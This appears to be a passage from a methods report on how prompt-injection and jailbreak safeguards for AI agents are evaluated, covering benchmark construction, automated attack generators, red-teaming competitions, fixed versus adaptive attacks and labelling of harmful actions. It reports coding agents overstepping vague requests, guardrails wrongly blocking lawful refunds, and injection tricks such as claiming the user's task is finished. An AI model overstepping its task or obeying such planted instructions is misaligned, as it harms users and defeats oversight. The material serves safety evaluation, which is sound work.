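AgentHarm's 440 tasks are 110 base tasks, each written in four versions. An agent that refuses to order a forged passport will probably also refuse when the request includes a hint about which tool to use. The 440 tasks therefore provide as much evidence as somewhere between 110 and 440 unrelated tasks, depending on how similar the agent's outcomes are across the four versions. The number of base tasks is the more cautious guide to the size of a set.

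When user tasks are crossed with attacker goals, each case shares a user task with some cases and an attacker goal with others. Each Workspace goal in the original AgentDojo appears in 40 cases, while each Banking goal appears in 16. A filter that stopped one Workspace goal, such as forwarding a security code, could therefore affect 6.4% of the whole set, while one that stopped a Banking goal would affect only 2.5% (own calculations). This difference exists because AgentDojo has more user tasks for Workspace, and nothing about the two harms justifies it.

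*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) accounts for these connections when it calculates the uncertainty of a rate. It groups AgentDojo runs that share a base case and Agent Security Bench runs that share an attack tool.

A paper can report more trials than its sample size. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tried seven attack templates on each of 130 AgentDojo pairs, for 910 trials per model and input channel. It counts a pair as a successful attack if any template works, so the denominator is 130.

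If a paper reports the number of original designs as well as the number of finished cases, readers can estimate how many cases share a design. *HarnessSafe* (2026) reports both for attacks that persist in places like an agent's memory. Its 72 memory cases came from 24 designs, and its 84 cases involving skills came from 18. *ClashBench* makes the same distinction when it compares benchmarks, noting that the 250 tasks in MobileSafetyBench come from 110 scenarios.

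### Thousands of copies of the same attack

Developers often use automated tools to find attacks that work, then train an agent to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a tool that finds more attacks also produces a better defence. The study ran two tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on the 560 AgentDyn cases. Each tool trains a model to write prompt injections and rewards it when one succeeds.

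Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once in 69% of cases and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained the target model on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for completing the user's task without obeying the injection, and supervised fine-tuning taught it to copy recorded good behaviour. They attacked the retrained models in 40 AgentDojo cases, using three methods the models had not seen in training. The table shows how many cases the most successful method hijacked (counts calculated from the paper's percentages).

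| Model and retraining | RL-Hammer injections | Cases hijacked | PISmith injections | Cases hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 | 11 of 40 | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 4,282 | 6 of 40 | 7,132 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 | 10 of 40 | 1,783 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 1,671 | 6 of 40 | 1,783 | 8 of 40 |

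The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the differences is large. The two Llama-8B collections are nearly the same size, so they hardly test whether size matters. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team picked these 40 cases because simple attacks had already worked on them with an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are decent evidence that a larger collection does not necessarily help, but much weaker evidence that it hurts.

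He et al. think the tools kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, not in the trick used. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy a variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the trick in each successful injection, then condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring tricks. Another model rated how well the dictionary explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept finding useful new tricks, its rating should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, while PISmith's stalled or fell after the first two of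 nine stages. The researchers' own tool, which earns extra reward for successful attacks that its dictionary can't explain, reached about 0.60 and 0.77. These results fit the explanation, though the ratings depend on a model's judgment and on one comparison set.

He and colleagues studied training data, but a test set made from such a collection would have the same problem. Suppose a set contains 100 attacks, where 91 reword one trick and the other nine each use a different trick. A safeguard that recognises only the common trick blocks 91% of the attacks but only one of the ten tricks. A claim that an agent withstood "thousands of attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without a count of the distinct tricks.

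### A test set without an attacker

Unprompted oversteps need a different kind of case because there is no malicious text to write. One option is to give the agent a legitimate request that leaves something important unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 task families, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. The researchers based each one on a documented incident, a known software vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool.

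Each family has 32 wordings, which vary in three ways:

- how clearly the user states the intended action (four levels)
- how clearly the user identifies the target, from a full name to something like "the old one" (four levels)
- whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared or live systems (two levels)

For each situation, the researchers wrote the clearest version by hand and derived the other 31 by swapping parts of the sentence. This produced 2,208 prompts, but they cover only 69 situations. The repetition is useful here because the environment and the correct action stay the same, so a difference in results between two wordings shows the effect of the wording.

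A run counts as a violation if the agent changes the wrong thing or does more than the task requires. The paper's abstract reports violations in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, but the main text specifies that this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.

| Agent and model | Runs in which it acted | Violations, all runs | Violations, runs in which it acted |
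|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27.0% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 58% | 32.2% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48% | 32.6% | 68% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83% | 46.3% | 56% |

The last column is this report's own calculation. DeepSeek-v4 has the highest violation rate over all runs but ties for the lowest among runs with an action. It rarely stopped to ask, so it had more opportunities to go wrong. The rate over all runs is therefore the better measure for a safeguard that makes agents ask before acting. The paper also has a column for runs without any recognised action, which is hard to reconcile with its definitions because adding it to the safe and violating runs gives totals of 115% to 121%.

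Unclear targets reduced safety the most. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that were fully safe fell from 67.9% when the target was completely specified to 8.6% when it was vaguest. Making the intended action less clear lowered the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. How far the damage could spread made almost no difference, with 42.4% of these runs fully safe when a mistake would stay contained and 43.0% when it could spread.

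So the overall violation rate depends heavily on the mix of wordings. Among runs in which the agent acted, 32% would be violations if every target were fully specified, and 91% if every target were as vague as possible (own calculations). UnderSpecBench uses each level equally often, which is sensible for an experiment but isn't based on how people write requests. The incidents don't show how people write them either. One incident, the deletion of GitLab's production database in 2017, happened years before anyone used coding agents like these. It shows that the operation is dangerous, but not how often an agent would get it wrong.

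### Whether the test items are harmful

A test has content validity if its items properly represent what it is supposed to measure. For a test of harmful behaviour, this means at least that complying with an item would really be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this for some of the 160 requests from the jailbreak comparison that they used in their repetition experiment. The requests were written for that comparison, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, and drew on companies' usage policies.

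One category was "political activities". OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular groups. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one of the ten requests and clearly wouldn't for two. They judged the other seven borderline. Many of the requests were only questions about whether the model could do something. One was whether it could help build an AI system for lobbying, with no cause or campaign named. Answering yes to that question is not lobbying. The one clear case was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it.

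The original comparison reported attack success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as a sign that the models were failing to follow the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. They found similar problems in the "adult content" category, which included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. High success rates without any jailbreak are a useful warning sign, because they may mean either that the model is unsafe or that it is sensibly answering harmless questions.

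Invalid items can also make a worse safeguard look better. In this invented test, half of the 100 supposedly harmful requests are in fact harmless:

| | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests fulfilled | Reported reduction | Real reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 | | |
| Safeguard A | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 15% | 50% |
| Safeguard B | 16 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 68% | 20% |

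Safeguard A recognises harm well, while Safeguard B mostly refuses anything that sounds sensitive. The test counts all 65 requests fulfilled without a safeguard as harm, so 40 of B's refusals count as harm reduction even though they prevented no harm.

For prompt injection, whether an action is harmful depends on who gave the instruction. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the researchers went through all 45 attacker goals in AgentDojo and the browser benchmark WASP and found, for each one, a situation in which a user might legitimately want the same thing. Sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside address could be part of a visa application, and a company might add an outsider as a project's owner when bringing in a new technical lead.

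Plausible stories are easy to invent, and some of these are far-fetched, such as forwarding a Facebook security code to a trusted partner. The finding doesn't invalidate the AgentDojo cases, because the user never asked for the action in them, but it does limit what they can test. A safeguard could score well by blocking every transfer of passport details, including those that users request. To check whether it blocks only the unrequested transfers, an evaluator needs matching cases in which the same action is requested once by the user and once by a planted instruction.

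## Setting how hard the attacks are

Two test sets can cover the same harms and still give very different reductions because the attacks in one are harder to resist. Much of the difficulty depends on what the attacker knew about the safeguard. A fixed attack is written in advance and doesn't change in response to the safeguard under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack after seeing how the safeguard reacts. A transferred attack is developed against one system and then tried on another.

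### What each kind of attack can support

In this invented example, an evaluator tests the email assistant in the same 100 scenarios with each kind of attack.

| Attacks | Success, no safeguard | Success, with safeguard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| Transferred | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Adaptive | 80% | 60% | 25% |

The fixed attacks come from a published list. The 95% figure is evidence that the safeguard stops those attacks, and probably close copies of them.

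For the transferred attacks, the evaluator revised the texts until 80 of them worked against the unprotected assistant, then tried the same texts with the safeguard on. The 75% applies to an attacker who has never come across the safeguard.

For the adaptive attacks, the evaluator put the same effort into attacking each version of the assistant and revised the attack texts against the version being tested. The 25% figure is the best guide to what to expect from a patient attacker, who can often buy access to a commercial product and practise on it.

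The evaluator has to attack the assistant equally hard with and without the safeguard. If the evaluator took the baseline from the fixed attacks (40%) and the protected rate from the adaptive ones (60%), the safeguard would seem to make the assistant more dangerous.

An adaptive result also depends on the attacker's skill. If the evaluator gets past the safeguard in 60 scenarios, a better attacker might get past it in 75. If the evaluator never gets past it, the safeguard may be excellent, or the evaluator may not be very good at attacking it.

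### The mix effect

Most test sets contain both easy and hard attacks, and the overall reduction depends on the proportions. Suppose that every attack succeeds without a safeguard, and that Safeguard A stops 95% of easy attacks and 20% of hard ones. If a share e of the attacks are easy:

relative reduction = e × 95% + (1 − e) × 20%

A safeguard that stops 95% of easy attacks and 20% of hard ones would stop 87.5% of attacks (85.5% + 2%) in a set that is 90% easy, but only 27.5% (9.5% + 18%) in a set that is 10% easy.

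The mix can also change which safeguard looks better. Safeguard B stops 70% of easy attacks and 60% of hard ones:

| Share of easy attacks | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 69% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 65% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 61% |

A wins if more than about 62% of the attacks are easy, and B wins otherwise. A developer who wanted A to win could add more easy attacks.

In real tests, easy attacks often fail even without a safeguard, which reduces their effect on the relative reduction. Each kind of attack is weighted by the harm it causes at baseline, which is its share of the set multiplied by its success rate without the safeguard. Suppose 90% of the attacks are easy but only 10% of those succeed at baseline, while all the hard ones do. Out of 100 attacks, the easy ones then cause 9 successes and the hard ones cause 10. Safeguard A prevents 8.55 of the easy successes and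 2 of the hard ones, so its reduction is 10.55 ÷ 19, or 56%, instead of 87.5%. Readers therefore need the baseline rate for each kind of attack as well as the number of cases.

The mix in real use wouldn't stay constant either, because attackers drop whatever the safeguard stops and keep whatever gets through.

### Red-teaming competitions

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In a public competition, many people do this for prize money, and they can adapt their attacks because they quickly see whether each attempt worked.

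*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make agents built on 22 AI models break their rules. In one of the 44 scenarios, the agent was a medical clerk that must not reveal one patient's records to another. Participants could attack directly, by typing to the agent as its user, or indirectly, by planting instructions in data the agent would read. AI judges scored the attempts, and human experts reviewed appeals where necessary.

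Just over 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4% (own calculation). But attackers broke every model repeatedly, on every behaviour the organisers had targeted.

Gray Swan's later arena for indirect prompt injection produced the data in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). It tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing, which is harder than hijacking it openly. The arena had 13 models and 464 participants, with 37 target behaviours in its two main waves. Participants could make several attempts before submitting one. After the organisers removed duplicates, the data contained 271,588 chats, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successful attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) gives the total as more than 272,000 attacks and reports that no model resisted all of them.

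These counts give several success rates:

| Competition | Denominator | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 challenge | Attempts | 3.4% |
| 2025 challenge | User sessions | 12.7% |
| 2025 challenge | Target behaviours, for each model | 100% |
| 2026 arena | Chats | 3.2% |
| 2026 arena | Submissions | 12.8% |

(The 3.4%, 3.2% and 12.8% are this report's own calculations.) The similarity between the 12.7% and the 12.8% is a coincidence, and doesn't show that nothing changed between the two competitions. The 12.7% is a share of sessions and includes direct attacks, while the 12.8% is a share of the attacks participants chose to submit, all of which were indirect. The two competitions also tested different models.

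The success rates per attempt look reassuringly low mainly because they include the failed attempts attackers make while learning what works. An attacker who fails 40 times while working out what an agent refuses to do, and then succeeds once, has a success rate of 2.4%.

The overall success rate in the 2025 results also depends on the mix of direct and indirect attacks. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an illegal purchase, the rates were 36.8% for indirect attacks and 4.2% for direct ones. If the overall rate of 12.7% pools all sessions, about a third of them were indirect. With an even split, the overall rate would have been 16.4% for the same agents and attackers (own calculations).

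Comparing two models within one competition is safer than comparing two competitions, but it still takes care. OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 challenge late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. Participants had presumably become better at attacking by then. In the 2026 arena, the organisers hid the models' names behind aliases that differed for each participant, and made the default choice of model effectively random. Otherwise, the best attackers might all have targeted the same famous model. An evaluator measuring a safeguard this way should run the protected and unprotected agents at the same time and not tell participants which is which.

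Prizes also affect what people try. The 2025 challenge paid partly for the total number of successful breaks, which gave participants a reason to reuse one good trick on many targets.

NIST, the US standards agency, describes such competitions as a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under adversarial pressure. They are very good at showing that an agent can be broken, but the rates they produce are much less useful outside the competition.

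### Attacks chosen because they worked

Zou and colleagues turned their results into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART). They filtered the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge, then sampled up to five for each combination of behaviour and model, which left 4,700 attacks. Attack success rates on a benchmark built this way start near 100% because it excludes failed attacks, which here numbered 1.7 million.

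An earlier competition shows how strong this effect can be. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports separate results for prompts that people tried in a practice area and prompts they submitted for scoring. Of the 560,161 practice prompts, 7.7% worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 submissions. The challenges were the same, but people mostly submitted prompts they had reason to think would work.

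ART's near-100% figure applies to behaviours, not single attacks. Zou and colleagues ran the benchmark on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one query per behaviour, the models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. The gap exists partly because ten queries give an attack more chances to work, and also because an attack that worked once doesn't always work again, especially on a different model.

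This can produce a reduction out of nothing. Take 1,000 invented attacks, of which 100 are strong and work 90% of the time, while 900 are weak and work 10% of the time. An evaluator tries each one once and keeps the successes:

| | Attacks tried | Succeed and stay in the set | Succeed again on a second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Weak | 900 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 90 |

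An evaluator who selects 180 attacks because each has worked once might call the baseline 100%. But if only 90 of them work on a second try, even with no change to the agent, then a useless safeguard added before that try would appear to halve the harm. The evaluator can prevent this by rerunning the selected attacks without the safeguard and using that rate, 50%, as the baseline.

The attack success rate also depends on which model the attacks originally beat. When Zou and colleagues tried each model's successful attacks on the other models, the attacks succeeded most often on the model they came from. A company that tests its new model with attacks that beat its old one should therefore expect a lower attack success rate on the new model, even if fresh attacks would work equally well on both. The drop may be smaller when both models come from the same developer, because such models tended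 to share weaknesses.

Attacks that had beaten more robust models were more likely to work on other models too. A set of attacks collected from a robust model is therefore likely to be harder than one collected from a weak model, even if every attack in both sets succeeded against the model it came from. Some attacks also worked across many behaviours and models with only small changes. One family of very similar attacks caused violations in 58% of behaviours on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

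Choosing attacks that have worked before still has a practical advantage, because the evaluator needs fewer of them. Getting 100 harmful outcomes without the safeguard takes about 3,000 attacks if 3.4% of them work, but only about 100 if nearly all of them do. The relative reduction is then a useful measure of how well the safeguard handles attacks that can beat the unprotected agent. But the absolute reduction depends on how the attacks were selected. A fall from 100% to 20% is a reduction of 80 points only because the set was built to start at 100%.

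### Retesting with a stronger attacker

Researchers who publish a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with stronger, adaptive attacks, which got past them. The title refers to the attacker's advantage of being able to study a defence after it is published or released.

The study included a human competition with ten models and five defences. Each challenge combined a user task and an attacker goal from AgentDojo. An automated attack counted if the agent achieved the attacker's goal, but a human attack counted only if the agent also completed the user's task. If people and programs had the same success rate, the people would therefore have done better, because they faced a stricter test. The competition also paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, so its attacks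 are a sample of short ones.

OpenAI has measured how much the attacker matters when everything else stays the same. It trained a model, GPT-Red, to find attacks automatically and tested it against GPT-5.1 on an internal copy of the indirect-injection arena. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, none of which it had trained on, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. A scenario counted as a success if any attempt worked, so both rates depend on the number of tries as well as on skill.

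Suppose a safeguard lowered the human rate from 13% to 2%. A company could honestly report a relative reduction of 85% (own calculation), but readers could infer little from it about how the safeguard would perform against GPT-Red. GPT-Red's baseline is 84%, and it might get around the safeguard in most of those scenarios or in none. An evaluator would have to run GPT-Red against the protected agent to find out.

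### One model under direct and indirect attack

A model's scores can differ greatly between attack types, even when they all look close to perfect. OpenAI published safety results for two models on October 7, 2026, in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on instruction hierarchy, which tests whether the model keeps to its higher-ranking instructions under direct attack, and 97.13% on indirect prompt injection. GPT-6 Luna scored 99.79% and 95.80% on the same tests.

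Sol fails on 0.01% of direct attacks and 2.87% of indirect ones. The difference is less than three percentage points, but the indirect rate is 287 times as high. Because 0.01% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 190 to 570. A test set with 90% direct attacks and 10% indirect ones would give Sol a failure rate of 0.30%. With the proportions reversed, the rate would be 2.58% (own calculations).

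Improvements between models depend on the attack type as well. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same tests both times, the changes are:

| Model line and attack type | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 | Relative change in failures |
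|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, direct | 0.05% | 0.01% | −80% |
| Sol, indirect | 3.77% | 2.87% | −24% |
| Luna, indirect | 2.94% | 4.20% | +43% |

(The GPT-6 failure rates and the changes were calculated for this report.) A launch post could truthfully lead with the 80% figure, but the 24% figure is more useful to most people who let an agent read their email. Those using Luna would also want to know that indirect attacks seem to have become more successful.

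The October tests also reportedly used GPT-Red, in connection with adversarial training, in which a model practises against attacks. If Sol practised against the same attacker that later tested it, it may do better in that test than against other attackers. The results are also hard to compare over time if GPT-Red improved between August and October, because the newer models would have faced a stronger attacker.

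### The case for fixed sets

With adaptive attacks, a safeguard can look worse than its competitor just because its evaluators were better at attacking or made a more honest effort. A fixed set of attacks avoids this problem. An evaluator can run the same attacks today and in a year, against any number of safeguards, and attribute a difference in results to the safeguard and ordinary variation between runs. Other researchers can also repeat the test to check the results.

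Replaying stored attacks also takes less time, labour and money than running a new challenge. The 2025 challenge took a month, almost 2,000 people and a six-figure prize fund. A script can replay 4,700 stored attacks every time a developer changes a line of the safeguard, which is a good way to notice that an earlier fix has stopped working.

However, a fixed set tests an agent only against known attacks, and developers can learn those attacks too. Without any dishonesty, they can train on them or keep adjusting a safeguard until its score stops improving. In the earlier experiments with automated attack tools, even models trained on thousands of working injections sometimes failed against unfamiliar methods. A low attack success rate on an old, public set is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, though a high rate is still strong evidence that it isn't.

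Keeping the attacks secret and replacing them regularly helps prevent developers from overfitting to known attacks. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard for ART for this reason, with new attacks from later competitions. The indirect-injection arena now recurs as well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in late 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August. But each new round brings new attacks and more experienced attackers, so one model's August score isn't directly comparable with another's April score. To compare them, the organisers would have to test the older model in the August round too, or keep some of April's attacks in the August set.

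A published reduction measured on a fixed set of attacks is enough to support the claim that the safeguard stops those attacks. Claiming that it protects users from attackers requires adaptive tests, with the attacker's budget and knowledge of the safeguard stated next to the result.

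## Labelling which actions are harmful

The invented email example assumed a judge who is always right, but real judges make mistakes, and even careful people can disagree about some cases. An evaluator can label outcomes by checking what changed in the test environment, applying fixed rules, asking people or asking an AI model. Each method misses some harms, and labelling errors can make a safeguard look much better or worse than it is.

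### Final states and fixed rules

A final-state check compares the environment after a run with what the attacker wanted. If the goal was to move money to a certain account, a program reads the balances. The check always labels the same final state the same way, and nothing the agent writes can influence the label. But it misses harm that doesn't change the environment, such as an agent reading a user's bank statements for an attacker.

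Rules check the actions themselves. Luo and colleagues describe typical rules, such as checks on which tools the agent called, in what order and with what parameters. Rules are inexpensive and easy to inspect, but they catch only what their writers thought of.

Mou and colleagues relied mainly on rules to build TS-Bench, the set of recorded tool calls on which they tested their safeguard's classifier. They labelled each step safe, controversial or unsafe, with different rules for each source of test records:

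- **AgentHarm:** people first identified the harmful tools. In a malicious task, using one of these is unsafe and any other call is controversial. When a user asked for a fake video of two politicians, making the video was controversial and posting it as real was unsafe.
- **Agent Security Bench:** the benchmark itself divides attack tools into aggressive and non-aggressive ones. Using an aggressive tool is unsafe, and using a non-aggressive one is controversial.
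- **AgentDojo:** a step that serves the attacker's goal is unsafe if it changes the environment. If it changes nothing, the researchers drop it from the test as ambiguous.

In one Agent Security Bench record, an agent obeys an attacker's instruction to open a named patient's psychological data. The step is labelled only "controversial" because the tool is called "DataRetrieval" and counts as non-aggressive, though most patients would probably call it a serious breach. Under the AgentDojo rule, a step that only read private data for an attacker would not count as harmful at all.

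### Human annotators

People can take context into account, but they often disagree. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) contains 1,000 records of step-by-step plans, half of which lead to something unethical. For a sample of these, at least two annotators rated each record from 0 (ethical) to 5 (most unethical). They saw only the steps before the first openly unethical one. The benchmark measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

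alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.469, so the annotators disagreed a little over half as much as they would have by chance. Reducing the ratings to a choice between ethical and unethical didn't improve agreement (alpha was 0.464). Agreement was lowest in cybersecurity, where the annotators had a background in the field.

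These figures exclude annotators who performed very poorly, so agreement among everyone recruited was probably lower. Alpha rose to 0.624 when the researchers included the labels from GPT-5-mini, which had written the records. They take this as support for the model's labels, but the excluded annotators were presumably those who disagreed most with those labels, which weakens that support.

The annotators' task was also hard because they had to guess what a plan would lead to. People should agree more often about harm that has already happened. But a safeguard that reviews actions in advance has to make the same kind of guess, and an evaluator who grades its decisions needs labels for these cases.

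### AI judges

An AI judge can read thousands of runs at little cost. Luo and colleagues compared ten models' judgments with human labels on 817 security records, of which 409 were unsafe. Accuracy ranged from 50% for Llama 3.1 8B, no better than chance, to 77% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

The researchers' own method, AgentAuditor, gives the judge similar past cases with worked explanations of their labels. This raised the range to 78–93%. The best result, 93.2%, was close to the 94.3% average for a single human annotator on the same records.

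AgentAuditor takes its examples, already labelled by people, from the dataset it is judging. The researchers leave those examples out of the scoring, but AgentAuditor can still learn the annotators' standards from them. Its near-human accuracy shows that it can reproduce that team's labels, but another team might have labelled the records differently.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss dangerous cases or raise false alarms. On an older set of records called R-Judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking caught 83% of the dangerous cases and was right 81% of the time overall. When prompted to reason step by step, without any examples, it caught 90% of the dangerous cases, but its overall accuracy fell to 78% because it raised more false alarms. Luo and colleagues attribute the additional false alarms to the model overanalysing unlikely risks.

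### The same action with and without permission

Whether an action is harmful sometimes depends on facts outside the action itself. A customer-service agent is allowed to issue a $75 refund if a manager has delegated that power to it, but not after the manager has withdrawn it. A check of the final state would show the same refund in both cases.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem. It contains 50 scenarios, each with one operation, one policy and four versions of the evidence about who authorized what. The operation is allowed in two versions and forbidden in the other two, so a guardrail that always allows refunds, for example, or always blocks them, gets half the refund cases wrong.

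Three annotators with security experience labelled the 200 cases independently, and all three agreed on 186. Their Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.91. Agreement was much higher than in *PreAct-Bench*, probably because these annotators had a written policy to apply. They also saw all four versions of a scenario together, which makes the decisive difference easier to spot.

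The researchers then tested eight guardrails on 160 of the cases. If a guardrail allowed an operation, a program carried it out in a test environment and checked the result. If the guardrail blocked the operation or gave no usable answer, the program did not carry it out.

| Guardrail | Forbidden operations carried out (of 80) | Lawful operations stopped (of 80) | No usable decision (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
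| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 (8%) | 15 (19%) | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 (18%) | 8 (10%) | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 (21%) | 11 (14%) | 0 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 (59%) | 34 (43%) | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 (73%) | 4 (5%) | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 (90%) | 0 | 0 |

(The percentages and the counts of lawful operations stopped are this report's own calculations.) Qwen3Guard did so badly because it screens for dangerous content, and the text of a refund contains none. The researchers included it as a control for this reason. A safeguard like this could do well on a test full of requests for weapons and malware and still let through nearly every unauthorized payment.

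Neither perfect score was repeated on a harder test, for which Jing and colleagues used 1,215 access requests from public examples for OpenFGA and Cedar, two programs that decide who may access what under a written policy. The programs supplied the labels, so there was no disagreement to resolve, but the labels are only as sensible as the policies. GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly approved 12 of the 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied 174 of the 767 permitted ones. Qwen3.5-27B made one wrong approval and ten wrong denials.

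### Refusals and failed reviews

Many tests treat a refusal as a safe outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreaking studies do this, although researchers increasingly question it. Safety depends on what the agent did, which its reply may not show. An email assistant might send two phishing emails before declining to write a third, so it has done harm despite refusing. Or it might agree to the whole job but do no harm because it fails to find any addresses.

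For AgentHarm, Mou and colleagues report how often the agent refused and a score for how much of the harmful task it completed. They tested a simple safeguard called the sandwich defence on agents running two different models.

| Model | Harmful requests not refused | Relative reduction | Harmful-task score | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5% → 22.2% | 41% | 23.5 → 13.7 | 42% |
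| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.0% → 50.0% | 14% | 34.1 → 33.4 | 2% |

(The shares not refused and the reductions are this report's own calculations.) With GPT-4o, the evaluator's choice of outcome makes no difference. With Qwen2.5-14B, the agent refused noticeably more often but completed almost as much harmful work, possibly because many of the extra refusals were for tasks it would have failed anyway.

A blocked action doesn't always reflect a correct decision. In one of Jing and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-9B had to give its decision along with a structured list of reasons and evidence. None of the 80 forbidden operations went ahead, but the model correctly denied only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, the system couldn't read the model's badly formatted answer, so it blocked the operation by default. Only 10 of the 80 lawful operations went ahead.

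After the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 71 permitted operations went ahead, and still no forbidden ones did. A count of prevented harms would be the same for the broken and repaired versions, so evaluators should record unreadable decisions separately from denials.

### What a middle category does

A "controversial" label is more honest than forcing every borderline step into one of two groups. But a harm rate needs a numerator, so the evaluator eventually has to decide where the controversial steps go. In TS-Bench, that decision can more than double the harmful share (own calculations):

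| Source of the steps | Safe | Controversial | Unsafe | Harmful share, controversial steps counted as safe | Harmful share, controversial steps counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,700 | 1,466 | 1,071 | 20% | 48% |
| AgentHarm | 206 | 315 | 210 | 29% | 72% |
| AgentDojo | 868 | none | 352 | 29% | 29% |

Whether controversial steps are labelled safe or harmful also changes the reduction. Suppose a safeguard stops 95% of the unsafe steps from Agent Security Bench but only 20% of the controversial ones. Its relative reduction is 95% if controversial steps count as safe and 52% if they count as harmful (own calculation).

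Whether "controversial" counts as harmful or safe can also change which classifier looks best. On the AgentHarm steps, Mou and colleagues' classifier, TS-Guard, was right 85% of the time and GPT-4o 75% when "controversial" counted as harmful. When it counted as safe, TS-Guard's accuracy fell to 65% and GPT-4o's rose to 79%.

Some of this difference comes from the classifiers' own "controversial" ratings. The AgentDojo steps have no controversial labels, so their true labels are the same under both readings. Yet TS-Guard caught 89% of the harmful steps when its controversial ratings counted as harmful and 53% when they counted as safe, because it had rated 129 of the 352 harmful steps as controversial (own calculation). In real use, it would stop those 129 steps only if the developer set it to block controversial actions.

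Luo and colleagues used human annotators to relabel the ambiguous cases in one set of 1,476 records, first under a strict standard and then under a lenient one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the strict labels 83% of the time and with the lenient labels 74% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 78% and 90%. Which model is the better judge therefore depends on the standard used.

An evaluator who uses a middle category for borderline actions should publish two reduction figures, one counting those actions as harmful and one counting them as harmless. If the evaluator publishes only one, readers need to know how the borderline actions were counted and whether the evaluator decided that before seeing the results.

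### How a judge's errors change the reduction

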